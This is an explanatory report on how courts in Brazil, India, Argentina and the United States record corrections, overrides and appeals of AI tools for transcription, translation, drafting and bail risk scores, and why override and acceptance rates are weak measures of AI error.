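# How often court AI is corrected, overridden or challenged, and what that says about its errors

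## From an AI suggestion to a signed decision

Courts with very large backlogs, including those in Brazil and India, use AI to sort incoming cases, transcribe hearings, translate documents, draft text and sometimes recommend how a case should end. The usual rule is that the software only makes suggestions and a person decides. To show that a tool works, courts often point out how rarely that person changes its output or how few appeals succeed. Both figures depend on whether a clerk checks the output, whether a judge signs the decision and whether the losing party appeals.

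Brazil has the best-documented path from AI suggestion to signed decision. *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025), issued by the National Council of Justice (CNJ, by its Portuguese initials), governs AI in the country's courts. In the CNJ's survey, *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), 33 of the 51 courts that responded had AI in production. IT staff filled in 78.4% of the forms, so the survey is a good guide to what courts have installed but not to what reviewers do with it.

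### What a reviewer sees

An *AI suggestion* here means any output that a court tool gives a person to use. Four kinds matter, and they differ most in how much work they take to check.

Labels and precedent matches are the easiest to check. A classifier assigns a new petition a subject, groups it with similar cases or attaches an earlier ruling that may control the result. A clerk can usually confirm a label in under a minute by opening the petition, but must also read the precedent to confirm a match.

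Transcripts and translations are harder to check than they look. A bad transcript can still read fluently, so the only reliable check is to listen to the recording. Checking a translation takes someone who reads both languages, and a busy registry may not have one.

Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, can draft a summary of the file, a paragraph of reasoning or a whole judgment. Maranhão (2024), in *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, a study for the CNJ, warned that readers cannot distinguish such text from human writing and that it can refer to facts or documents that do not exist. An invented case, quotation or paragraph of a ruling is called a *hallucinated citation*. To check a draft, the reviewer has to go back to the file and the case law, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

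Risk scores and recommended outcomes are the hardest to verify, because checking a recommendation more or less means deciding the case. Brazil prohibits its courts from justifying decisions with tools that predict crimes or reoffending. It allows tools that conclude how the law applies to a set of facts or calculate the amount of damages, but classes them as high-risk.

Generative drafting is already the largest category of court AI in Brazil. The CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) lists 82 generative projects, 57 that classify or forecast and 17 that do both. Courts regularly used 92 of the mapped projects.

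### One small claim

In an invented but ordinary case, an airline cancels a passenger's flight, she spends the night in the terminal, and she sues in a Brazilian small-claims court for 5,000 reais. At the hearing she testifies that the airline did not offer her a hotel.

**The suggestion.** The court's tools label the claim, match it with earlier rulings on cancelled flights, transcribe the hearing and draft a judgment. The transcript omits the word "not", so the draft states that the airline offered a hotel. It proposes an award of 2,000 reais. Article 21 of the resolution requires the system to tag automatically produced items as AI output in its usage logs, so there is a record that software produced the transcript and the draft.

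**The clerk's check.** The clerk could catch the mistake by playing the recording. Whether she does depends on her workload and on how much her judge insists on checking, which may vary between judges. In *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, Galf (2026) interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo civil judge who moved to a high-volume court intending to use AI from the start. He called the caseload absurdly large and repetitive. He said that he constantly tells his team to check everything, and that this was no "blind delegation".

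If the clerk restores the missing word, a court that keeps both versions can count the change, but the resolution doesn't require courts to keep both. If she changes nothing, the record looks the same whether she listened for twenty minutes or clicked "accept" after two seconds. A court could log how long the file stayed open, but people leave files open while they do other things.

The judge could check the draft against the recording, but a clerk has already passed it, which gives him a reason to trust it. The clerk, however, may have relied on the judge to read it closely. His signature makes him responsible for the decision, but it is weak evidence of how carefully he read the draft.

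**Notice to the parties.** The passenger receives the judgment, which may or may not mention AI. She is the first reader who was there that night, and she will see at once that the sentence about the hotel is false. But she cannot tell whether the error came from a transcription tool, an AI-generated draft, a careless clerk or a judge who misheard.

She has to decide whether 3,000 reais is worth the cost and wait of an appeal. If she appeals, the appeal judges compare the judgment with the file, which contains the faulty transcript. The judgment and the file agree, so the error looks like evidence unless somebody plays the recording. The appeal produces a written ruling, but if the judges raise the award to 4,000 reais, they will give a legal reason and have no need to mention software.

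### Three levels of error, and three ways to notice them

This story contains three kinds of error. The transcript that omits "not" is a *wrong output*, the sentence about the hotel is a *wrong statement in the decision*, and the reduced award is a *wrong outcome*.

A mistake at one level doesn't always reach the next. If the clerk had fixed the transcript, the only error would have been the AI's output. If the judge had awarded the full sum for the cancellation alone, the false sentence would have stayed in the judgment, but the passenger wouldn't have lost any money. A later level can also go wrong when an earlier one is sound. A wrong label can put a claim in the wrong queue and delay it for months, even if the eventual decision contains no false sentence, and a judge can reach the wrong outcome by rejecting a sound recommendation.

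Three human acts bring errors to light, and each has its own blind spot.

| Act | Definition | Level it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Court staff change an AI suggestion before anyone uses it | Wrong output | Errors that staff did not look for or did not recognise |
| Override | A judge or official departs from an AI recommendation | A recommendation that would have led to a wrong outcome, in the judge's view | Wrong recommendations that the judge agreed with |
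| Challenge | A party appeals or asks for reconsideration of a decision | Wrong statement or wrong outcome | Errors that the losing party did not notice or could not afford to contest |

A correction, override or challenge does not prove that the AI made an error. Clerks rewrite correct drafts because they dislike the style, judges depart from good recommendations, and parties appeal sound judgments. A challenge also targets the decision as a whole, so even a successful one seldom identifies the tool as the source of the error.

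### What Brazil requires

The CNJ adopted Resolution 615 on 11 March 2025 to replace a 2020 text that predated generative tools in the courts. Courts had twelve months from publication to make existing projects comply.

The CNJ's wording on human review is firm. Courts may not use a system that prevents people from reviewing or modifying its results. Judges and staff may use generative AI as an aid, but judges may not let it decide without their own "guidance, interpretation, verification, and review", and they remain fully responsible for what they sign. Under Articles 32 and 34, staff must be able to inspect the generated content and the data behind it, nothing may bind them to the proposed solution, and the judge must be able to modify any output. Article 2 is weaker. It lists human participation at every stage as a principle but exempts auxiliary tools and decision support, which make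 up most of what courts use. The later articles restore review at the point of use, but the CNJ never defines what counts as having reviewed something. The text requires no minimum sample, second reader or test of whether reviewers catch mistakes.

The monitoring duties depend on a tool's risk class. For high-risk tools, courts must record how much human supervision the results received, keep automatic operating logs where technically possible, and publish the findings of an impact assessment. Sorting, transcription, summaries, precedent searches and supporting text for judgments all count as low-risk, provided a person supervises them. So does a preparatory step for a high-risk task. For low-risk tools, the resolution requires registration, tagging of AI output in the logs and periodic review, but it does not require a record of how much supervision took place. In the passenger's case, the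 transcript that lost a "not" is low-risk. The draft is harder to classify, because help with wording is low-risk but putting a figure on damages is high-risk.

A national committee sets the audit protocol and should ensure that every system is audited before launch and at intervals afterwards, "whenever possible". Its monitoring is not disciplinary. Courts must report adverse events to it within 72 hours of identifying them. This helps with outages and data leaks but does little about errors that nobody identifies. Two other provisions weaken the audit trail. Contracted systems must offer the option of not storing prompts, or of deleting them. This is a sensible privacy measure, but it also removes material an auditor would want to read. And where a court offers no tool of its own, judges and staff may subscribe privately to a commercial one and report that use to the court, so the record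 depends on what they report.

The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders may see audit and monitoring reports, and they sit on the committee, where they can speak but not vote. The resolution lists "contestability" among its principles but provides no procedure for the passenger to obtain the log of her own case.

Courts must tell users in plain language that they employ AI and that its proposals are advisory and subject to a human decision; notices and explanatory guides are enough. The judge who signs a judgment decides whether to mention AI in it. In either case, the court's internal system must automatically register the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. *Magistrado é obrigado a informar o uso de IA na decisão?* (Menna Barreto, 2026) concludes that judges have no obligation to disclose AI use in a decision, while noting the general duty to inform. *Judiciário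 ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, November 2026) reports that a manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges also allows AI to assist with practically every step of a decision without express notice to the parties. The CNJ's March 2026 amendment, *Resolução Nº 674*, changed only the committee's membership.

The rule can be defended because disclosing AI use within the court lets colleagues review one another's text. According to Maranhão, foreign courts that had issued guidelines by 2024 also asked for disclosure among colleagues but did not require it towards the parties. However, parties who are not told about the AI are less likely to challenge its output. For example, a passenger who knew that software had transcribed her testimony would ask for the recording.

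### How many judges use it, and how many say so

When the CNJ first looked, most judges and court staff who used generative AI did not tell colleagues or superiors. Maranhão, whose report drew on the survey, called this worrying because it hampers internal review. About half of judges and court staff had tried generative AI, not necessarily at work, and most of those who used it did so rarely or occasionally. Most relied on tools openly available on the internet, and few used tools supplied by their court.

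Two years later, use at work had become normal for judges. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports on a CNJ survey of 1,041 judges, of whom 84% use AI in their work. Among these users, 62.1% (about 540 judges) never mention it in their documents and 5.5% (fewer than 50) always do. The 84% is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of "about half", which also covered staff and use outside work. That 2024 figure is more relevant for staff, who make most of the first checks, but it is probably out of date.

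In the same survey, 97.1% of judges said they always review what the tool produces. That may be true, but it is self-reported, and judges who only skim a draft may consider it reviewed. The logs that Brazil requires could not be used to confirm or refute the claim.

An absence of recorded problems doesn't confirm that a court's AI works well. The CNJ's report treated it as confirmation for whole projects, taking the fact that courts had discontinued only one during the mapping period as a demonstration that the initiatives were sustainable. The same reasoning is common for single suggestions, where the usual measure is the *override rate*, the share of suggestions that reviewers change or reject, including corrections by staff. Suppose a tool labels 1,000 petitions and clerks change 20 of the labels, an override rate of 2%. The tool may have made 20 mistakes, all of which the clerks found.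 It may also have made 200, of which the clerks found only one in ten because they were in a hurry or had fallen into automation bias (the habit of following an automated suggestion without enough checking). The log would be identical in both cases, so a court can't tell a good tool from inattentive reviewers without finding out how many wrong labels its clerks let through.

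## How often court staff correct AI output

A court can't calculate an override rate, even a misleading one, without a record of what its clerks changed. Officials and developers have published little information of this kind about four well-known tools (MarIA in Brazil, Prometea in Argentina, and SUVAS and Adalat AI in India). They have mostly published counts of finished documents, accuracy claims from demonstrations and laboratory tests, and remarks about staff satisfaction.

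### Four ways to record a correction

The simplest way to record corrections is to log whether the clerk presses accept or reject for each label the software suggests. This gives the court a clear total for calculating a correction rate, but a clerk in a hurry may press accept to reach the next screen and then fix the label by hand. One click can also cover many files. *AI and Judicial Productivity*, a study of the courts of Fortaleza in Brazil, describes a system called MIDAS that groups case files with similar texts so that clerks can prepare several at once instead of one by one. If a court counted every file in a batch of forty as an accepted suggestion, a clerk could add forty acceptances to the statistics after glancing at one file.

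A court can also compare the software's original entry in a database field with the entry when the case closes. If the software entered "consumer law" as the subject in March and the field contains "air transport" at closing, somebody changed it. This takes no extra work from clerks, so it detects corrections that aren't recorded by a click. It also detects changes unrelated to error, such as when a claimant amends her claim. If the database keeps only the current value, the clerk's change erases the software's label, and the case looks as if a person labelled it from the start.

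The natural way to measure corrections to drafts and transcripts is to keep the AI's version and compare it with the text the judge signed. But the amount of change is a poor guide to how much the change mattered. In a 1,200-word draft for the cancelled-flight case, restoring the missing "not" changes less than 0.1% of the words, while replacing a 180-word opening with the judge's preferred wording changes 15%. The comparison also combines the clerk's corrections with the judge's own changes, so to separate them the court has to save another copy when the clerk hands the file on.

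Finally, people can complain to the help desk, to the developer or in a chat group. Complaints usually come with an explanation, which the other records lack. But they don't show the total number of transcripts, so ten complaints a month could come from a hundred transcripts or a hundred thousand.

### Transcription in India

Adalat AI is an Indian non-profit whose software turns courtroom speech into text. Its co-founder Arghya Bhattacharya said in a talk, reproduced in Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025), that more than 4,000 courtrooms in nine states used it. Since 1 November 2025, district courts in the state of Kerala have had to use it to record witness testimony. Rizwan (2025), in *Can AI Comprehend The Complexities Of Indian Courtrooms?*, reports that the Kerala High Court warns in its guidelines of "erroneous, incomplete, or biased results" from most AI tools and orders judicial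 officers to verify every transcript meticulously.

If the officers do so, every error in a Kerala transcript leads to a correction. The figures in circulation don't measure how often staff make corrections. In ThePrint's *4000 Indian courts have done away with typing*, the company's chief legal officer recalls a training session in Karnataka where four sceptical judges talked fast and mixed in legal terms to confuse the software. "But it was 95 per cent accurate all the time," he said. This is a vendor's recollection of a demonstration, given without a word count. Bhattacharya told his Stanford audience that lawyers in blind comparisons preferred Adalat AI's output to that of other models 70–80% of the time. This is a better test, since the lawyers could not favour a brand, but it only ranks outputs against one another, and the preferred transcript may still omit a "not". *Scalable Offline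 ASR for Command-Style Dictation in Courtrooms* (Nethil, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports results from live use, but these measure how long users wait when many of them dictate at once.

The most informative figures come from Adalat AI's *Vividh-ASR*, a benchmark the company assembled from public recordings. It measures *word error rate*, the number of word replacements, deletions and insertions needed to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct version. For Malayalam, Kerala's main language, the company's best released model had a word error rate of 39.64% overall and 46.10% on spontaneous speech. For Hindi, the best overall rate was 15.73%. These are base models, and the company's court product should do better because it adds legal vocabulary. Malayalam also packs a lot into single long words, so one misheard sound can make a whole word count as wrong.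 Even allowing for this, the results are far from 95% accuracy.

The word error rate is in effect the rate at which a perfect clerk would correct the transcript. If "95 per cent accurate" means a word error rate of 5%, a 1,000-word deposition needs about 50 changes. If the judge makes only 12, either that transcript was unusually good or about 38 errors went into the record. The tool saves the audio, so a court could find out which by having someone type up a sample of recordings from scratch and comparing the results with the court's transcripts.

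Bhattacharya's talk, the benchmark and ThePrint's reporting all lack a count of the changes that judges and staff make. The company would find it hard to produce one because, as Bhattacharya described the encryption system, each user holds the key and nobody else can read a judge's material without permission. That is a sensible way to protect testimony, but it leaves the counting to the courts. In Kerala, officers in charge of the rollout could include the count in their monthly reports on the recording of depositions, which are described in Moneylife's *Kerala Becomes 1st State To Make AI-based Witness Recording Mandatory*. The article also mentions accuracy tests in nine states, but its evidence from the Kerala pilot is strong feedback from judges and lawyers.

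Checking may be much lighter than the Kerala guidelines require. ThePrint describes a judge in Patna, Bihar, who used to write testimony by hand. He now skims the transcript, makes some corrections, and gets through eight cases a day instead of four. Under the old system, another judge would call him several times a day to ask what a handwritten deposition said, and the computer registrar of the Karnataka High Court recalls that dictation to typists took multiple rounds of corrections. A court that starts counting corrections to the software's transcripts should also count corrections to typists' work, because the software's correction rate means little without that comparison.

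Leah Verghese, a lawyer at the Indian civil-society organisation DAKSH, has warned that software may transcribe the claimant's name "Noel" as "no". A log that recorded only the share of words changed would make that correction look trivial. Verghese told Rizwan that no standard framework exists for assessing AI tools before courts adopt them.

### Translation in India

SUVAS is the Indian Supreme Court's software for translating judgments out of English. Retired judicial officers, translators and advocates are paid to check and correct its output before publication. According to a 2023 circular from the Delhi District Courts, the chief justice wanted about 36,000 judgments available in Hindi by 26 November that year. If none had been translated by the start of September, when the circular was at most weeks old, meeting that deadline would have required more than 400 judgments a day.

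The published figures are counts of translated judgments. A government reply in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, put the total on 27 September 2024 at 36,302 Supreme Court judgments in Hindi and 37,661 in other Indian languages. A later reply to the Parliament of India raised the second figure to 42,765 and gave the vetters' fee as 100 rupees for each page of the English original. The fee doesn't depend on how many mistakes a page contains, so a vetter who reads quickly earns more per hour than one who reads carefully. The payment records will show how many pages people vetted but not what they changed.

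When the Supreme Court was still testing translation tools, it aimed for more than 90% accuracy, with people handling "the remaining 10 per cent", ThePrint reported at the time. Mistranslated sentences aren't marked, so vetters have to check the whole translation against the original to find them. The court seems aware of this, since the challenges it listed for a 2025 reply in the Rajya Sabha included translation accuracy and the need for manual verification. By then, 14 High Courts were using AI to translate judgments.

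### Prometea's 96%

Prometea is a prosecutors' tool, although people often cite it as court AI. The prosecution service of the city of Buenos Aires launched it in 2017. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Argentina AI Justice Atlas*, it has automated around half of the prosecutors' ordinary workload. Corvalán's *Prometea* (2020) presents it as a model for transforming justice and public organisations. Corvalán was the city's deputy attorney general for administrative and tax matters, so his account comes from inside the service.

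Derecho Artificial, a Spanish-language compilation, repeats the findings that Prometea got 96% of its predictions right and that the city's highest court upheld 100% of its recommendations in 2018. It is unclear who calculated the 96% or what they checked the predictions against, and the figure can't be interpreted without knowing both.

Perhaps the developers held back some old cases and checked whether the software reached the same result as the office had. If so, the 96% measures how well the software imitates the office, including the office's mistakes. The figure would also need a baseline, because if 96 of every 100 near-identical claims end the same way, a program that always gives the usual answer scores 96% without reading the claims.

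Or perhaps "right" means that a prosecutor signed the draft. In that case the figure is an acceptance rate, and using it as proof of accuracy is circular because it assumes that prosecutors caught every error the software made.

Suppose the software drafts 100 opinions a month and 20 are wrong. In a busy month, the prosecutor catches 4 of the errors and signs the other 96 drafts, 16 of them wrong. If accuracy is measured by the share of drafts accepted, the software is 96% accurate. The office then hires a second reader, and the next month the two of them catch 16 errors. Only 4 wrong opinions go out, but the software's measured accuracy falls to 84%, even though it made as many errors as before. An office that advertises its acceptance rate as accuracy therefore has a reason not to hire a second reader.

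The 2018 result is stronger evidence because judges don't work for the prosecution service. But they could see the AI's recommendation when they ruled, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a blind audit, in which someone decides the case without seeing the recommendation.

Best Practice AI's *The Public Prosecutor's Office of the City of Buenos Aires*, an entry in a database of AI projects, reports that 33 suggested rulings were all approved and that the tool was in use on 84 other pending cases. It is unclear from the entry whether prosecutors or judges approved the rulings. The sample is also small. If reviewers rejected one draft in twenty over the long run, they would still approve 33 in a row nearly one time in five.

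### When the judge decides first

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a court in Shenzhen, China, where the judge first decides the case, a large language model writes reasons for that decision, and the judge revises them. They expect this pattern to last. An adoption rate for such a court, meaning the share of generated documents that judges use, would measure how well the model argues for a conclusion the judge has already reached. A document with well-written reasons would count as a success even if the conclusion was wrong.

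Researchers in Pakistan avoided this problem by asking people other than the judge. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports on a trial of an AI assistant for judges in which a language model, GPT-5-mini, compared judgments. It chose those written after training with the assistant 59% of the time. Two experienced lawyers reviewed its analysis of 90 pairs. They agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

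The 59% is a modest gain over the 50% expected by chance, and it relies on a model to judge quality. The 73% may be more useful for interpreting corrections. Two experienced lawyers disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs, so some of a reviewer's changes to a draft will reflect differences of opinion between competent people, and a correction rate of zero would be suspicious.

### A full log from outside the courts

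*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) compares AI drafts with final text, a method a court could also use. It studies a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks. An AI assistant drafts a report on each incident, and the analyst uses, edits or discards the draft before closing the incident. The researchers measured how much of the AI draft remained in each of 108 closing reports.

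Analysts reused 35 drafts word for word and wrote 10 reports from scratch, which leaves 63 that they used in part. From this one log, the override rate could be almost anything:

| What counts as an override | Result |
|---|---|
| The analyst wrote the report from scratch | 10 of 108 tickets, or 9% |
| The analyst changed anything at all | 73 of 108 tickets, or 68% |
| Share of the draft's text that did not survive, average | 14.5% |
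| Share of the draft's text that did not survive, median | 3.3% |

So two courts with the same staff and software could report correction rates of 3% and 68%. The text comparison also finds overlap when analysts write a report from scratch. The lowest reuse in the set was 27.5%, presumably because the draft and the report described the same incident.

The median also hides a split. At least 95% of the draft survived in 59 tickets and less than 75% in 28, with few tickets in between. The researchers conclude that analysts do little editing and mostly either accept a draft or reject it. The most common edit, made in 20 tickets, was to remove the recommended action and leave the analysis unchanged.

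This evidence comes from one team and 108 tickets, and clerks may behave differently. But if judges treated drafts the same way, they would rewrite the award and leave the account of the facts unchanged. In the cancelled-flight case, the false sentence about the hotel would then stay in the judgment.

### Complaints as a sign of quality

MarIA, a generative tool, drafts case reports at Brazil's Supreme Court. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2025) classes it as a tool for internal use, along with Logos at the Superior Court of Justice, ChatJT in the labour courts and Assis in Rio de Janeiro's state court. Outsiders don't see the drafts, so only judges and staff can complain about them until the judgment appears.

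The coordinator of the MarIA team has treated those complaints as a quality check. She told the magazine Rest of World in 2025 that the AI does high-quality work and that clerks complain immediately if something stops working, according to Sud.ua's *У Бразилії судова система впровадила понад 140 ШІ-проектів*, a Ukrainian report on the magazine's article. This is convincing evidence about outages, because a clerk whose drafting tool returns a blank page will report it.

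An omitted argument is harder to notice than a breakdown, because the tool keeps working. One clerk in the same report used to write short case summaries herself, but now MarIA writes the case reports and she reviews them. To notice that a report leaves out an argument, she has to know the file, which she used to learn by writing the summary. Her unit receives about 76 new cases a month, so she may well have time to read the files properly, but the coordinator's remark doesn't show whether she does.

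Complaints are most useful for finding errors when a tool makes many of them. In Kerala's first trials, Adalat AI produced Malayalam transcripts full of errors, ThePrint reports, and the company released an improved version before the state made the tool compulsory. Those errors were obvious without a benchmark. When most lines are right, readers have less reason to look for mistakes, so complaints can fall faster than errors do.

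The reporting channel also affects whether staff report errors. Adalat AI runs WhatsApp groups for each district, where judges and court staff raise problems and the company answers. Complaining is quick, and other users can confirm a fault. But a clerk who reports that last month's transcripts were wrong also reveals to the judges in the group that she approved them.

A lack of complaints can even mean that people have stopped using the tool. In the Pakistani trial, judges without training tended to use the assistant for about a month and then stop. Judges with specific training logged in 56 times on average, against 10 for those with only generic training. A court that counted complaints but not logins might conclude that the untrained judges were the most satisfied.

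Some complaints come from judges. Courtbook's *Supreme Court Criticizes Poor Translations in Court Documents* reports that Justice Maheshwari of India's Supreme Court objected to a translation that misrepresented the facts of a case, and said that machine translations need manual review. Counsel had filed that translation, so the episode is not evidence about SUVAS. It does show the sort of mistake that draws a complaint, since the error was serious enough to distort the facts and a judge was reading the document closely.

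Veja's *Justiça* describes a judge in Balsas, in the Brazilian state of Maranhão, whose rulings contained recurring errors and contradictory passages. The state court's oversight office became alarmed after his average output rose from 80 decisions a month to 969, or about one every ten minutes over twenty working days of eight hours. The court suspended him and opened an investigation. He admitted using AI and said he had followed all of the CNJ's recommendations.

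## How often judges depart from an algorithm's recommendation

The best measurements of overrides come from risk scores in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Spain, not from courts with very large backlogs. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, found the evidence overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. A local rule turns the score into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail, and the judge is free to ignore it. The recommendation and the decision are both short entries in a database, so researchers can count every disagreement.

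The percentages don't carry over to Brazil or India. Brazil's courts may not use crime prediction, so judges there have no such recommendations to override. Rejecting a risk score takes little effort, but a judge who rejects a draft judgment has to write another, so judges probably override drafts less often. Researchers can check whether a released defendant returned to court, but no later event would show whether the airline passenger should have received 2,000 or 5,000 reais. The way researchers worked out what an override rate means does carry over.

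### One score, two trials

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) works more like a points checklist than a chatbot. It uses a defendant's age and criminal record to rate the risks of a missed court date and a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a risk of violence. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own formula for turning scores into recommendations.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges at the first bail hearing received the PSA in only some cases. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, so which cases included the PSA was essentially random. Judges always had the police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. Cases entered the trial over 30 months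 between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. When judges saw the recommendation, they departed from it in 24.5% of cases. They were more lenient than it advised in 17.1% of cases, releasing the defendant without cash bail, and harsher in 7.4%, requiring cash bail.

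The researchers also calculated the recommendation for cases in which judges did not see it. Judges' decisions differed from it in 30.1% of those cases, but these were not overrides, because the judges had no advice to reject. Showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), or about one extra agreement in every 18 cases. A court that tracked only the cases in which judges saw the recommendation would report that they accept it about three times out of four, although they would have agreed with it 70% of the time without seeing it.

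*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Utah judges make the first bail decision from an online file, without a hearing, which is closer to how a busy registry works. They were much harsher than the tool. In 46.1% of all cases where the score was shown, and 52.7% where it was hidden, judges demanded cash bail although the tool recommended release. They were more lenient than the tool in only about 5% of cases in either group.

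So judges treated the recommendations as too harsh in Wisconsin and too lenient in Utah, although the scores behind them came from the same checklist. The direction of the overrides reflects how local judges disagreed with whoever wrote the local formula. That disagreement can be large even if the scores are as accurate as possible.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, from October 2016 to March 2020. The city had built its own risk score, which recommended detention only for defendants in the highest risk category, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, rejecting 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Because recommendations to release were far more common, the numbers of harsh and lenient overrides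 were roughly equal.

These figures depend on what counts as an override. The researchers classed defendants as released if they got out at any point before trial, and as detained if they couldn't pay their bail. If the tool recommends release and the judge sets bail she thinks the defendant can afford, but he can't pay it, the case counts as a harsh override that she may not have intended. The researchers argue that judges in practice use high bail to detain people. That is reasonable, but part of the 18% still reflects how much money defendants had.

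Pretrial officers can also reject the score, according to Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people in the pretrial systems of eight American jurisdictions. In the mid-Atlantic city, officers recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. A judge who follows such a recommendation overrides the algorithm by deferring to the officer.

The table compares the three courts. For Dane County and Utah, the last two columns show the number of departures divided by the number of cases with that kind of advice.

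| Court | Did judges see the advice? | Departures, all cases | Departures when the tool advised release | Departures when the tool advised bail or detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Yes | 24.5% | 11% | 48% |
| Dane County | No | 30.1% | 15% | 57% |
| Utah | Yes | 52% | 72% | 16% |
| Utah | No | 58% | 80% | 15% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Yes | 18% | 12% | 54% |

### The outcomes nobody sees

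Suppose a judge detains a man whom the algorithm would have released. Because he is in jail, nobody learns whether he would have skipped a court date or committed a burglary if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, since the judge's decision determines which outcomes enter the data.

The court eventually learns what people did after a judge released them against the tool's advice, but it can't learn what people detained against that advice would have done if released. For example, two judges might each detain 12 of the 100 people the tool would release, where one judge's 12 would all have fled and the other's would all have turned up for trial. Both judges would have the same override rate, and the people they released would have behaved the same way, so neither measure would show which judge was right. One worry is that a judge who releases the wrong person gets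 press coverage, while a judge who detains the wrong person gets no feedback.

Angelova and colleagues calculated that the raw data are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The range is this wide because the outcomes for detained defendants are missing, and the calculation allows for every one of them behaving if released or every one offending.

Even the outcomes that courts do see are easy to misread. If a tool puts a defendant's risk at 30% and the judge releases him, he will probably behave even if that estimate is right, so his good conduct doesn't prove that the tool was wrong. In Utah, when judges had the score and released defendants in line with the tool's recommendation, 11.8% were rearrested within two years. When judges demanded cash against the recommendation, 14.8% were. The higher rate isn't clear evidence that the judges had spotted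 risks the tool missed, because bail itself can affect rearrests. Some people who can't pay stay in jail, where they can't commit new offences, and having to pay may change how the others behave.

Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four groups: those who would not offend with or without cash bail, those who would offend either way, those who would offend only without it, and those who would offend only with it. A judge who overrides the algorithm to impose cash bail prevents offending only in the third group. No court record shows which group a person belongs to, because each person gets only one of the two decisions.

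Two research designs get around part of the problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the randomised trial in Dane County to compare judges' error rates with and without the score, even though they knew neither rate. One such error is requiring bail from someone who would have behaved if released. The rate of this error equals the share of all defendants who would have behaved if released, minus the share who were released and did behave. Nobody knows the first share, but because chance decided which cases came with a score, it should be about the same in both groups. It therefore cancels when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

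Angelova and colleagues had no such trial, but the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less by chance. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct they see is close to the misconduct of that whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct of the people released and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. That gave them an estimate of how the algorithm would have done on its own. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants:

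$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among people whom judge $j$ released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the estimated rate if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. A positive $\Delta_j$ means the judge did worse. Matching the release rates matters because a judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct, even without being better at predicting it. The method assumes that judges care only about misconduct, as the law in that city requires, and that the extended line is accurate. The researchers tried several ways of drawing the line and got similar results.

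### Overrides that helped and overrides that hurt

In the mid-Atlantic city, overrides made decisions worse on average. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same pattern in the peer-reviewed version of the paper.

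The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk levels and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court administrator therefore could not tell from override rates which of the 62 judges to trust.

The weaker and stronger judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they began detaining more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail. The stronger judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.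 The estimates are too noisy for the court to have used them to reliably identify individual judges as weaker or stronger.

In Dane County, by contrast, following the PSA's recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the judges made, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved without it. A large language model tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse, although the paper dates from 2024 and newer models might do better. Giving judges the PSA didn't measurably improve their decisions, and they weren't especially good at choosing when to override it. The researchers describe these results as an illustration of their method because the trial data were interim.

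The Dane County and mid-Atlantic judges have similar override rates in the table, with each group rejecting about half of the harsh recommendations and about one in nine of the lenient ones. But the Dane County judges did better than the tool, while in the mid-Atlantic city the tool did better than most of the judges.

Some of this comes from how each study measures performance. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they don't penalize a tool for being too strict overall. In their main comparison, Ben-Michael and colleagues count an unnecessary demand for bail as an error just as serious as releasing someone who then offends, so they penalize a strict tool heavily. A tool can rank defendants well and still draw the line between release and bail in the wrong place. A judge may override a tool because it ranks defendants badly or because it draws that line in the wrong place,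 and the log will look the same in both cases.

### Override rates and the quality of the tool

In several American studies, changes in override rates did not match changes in the tool, which suggests that the rates don't track its errors.

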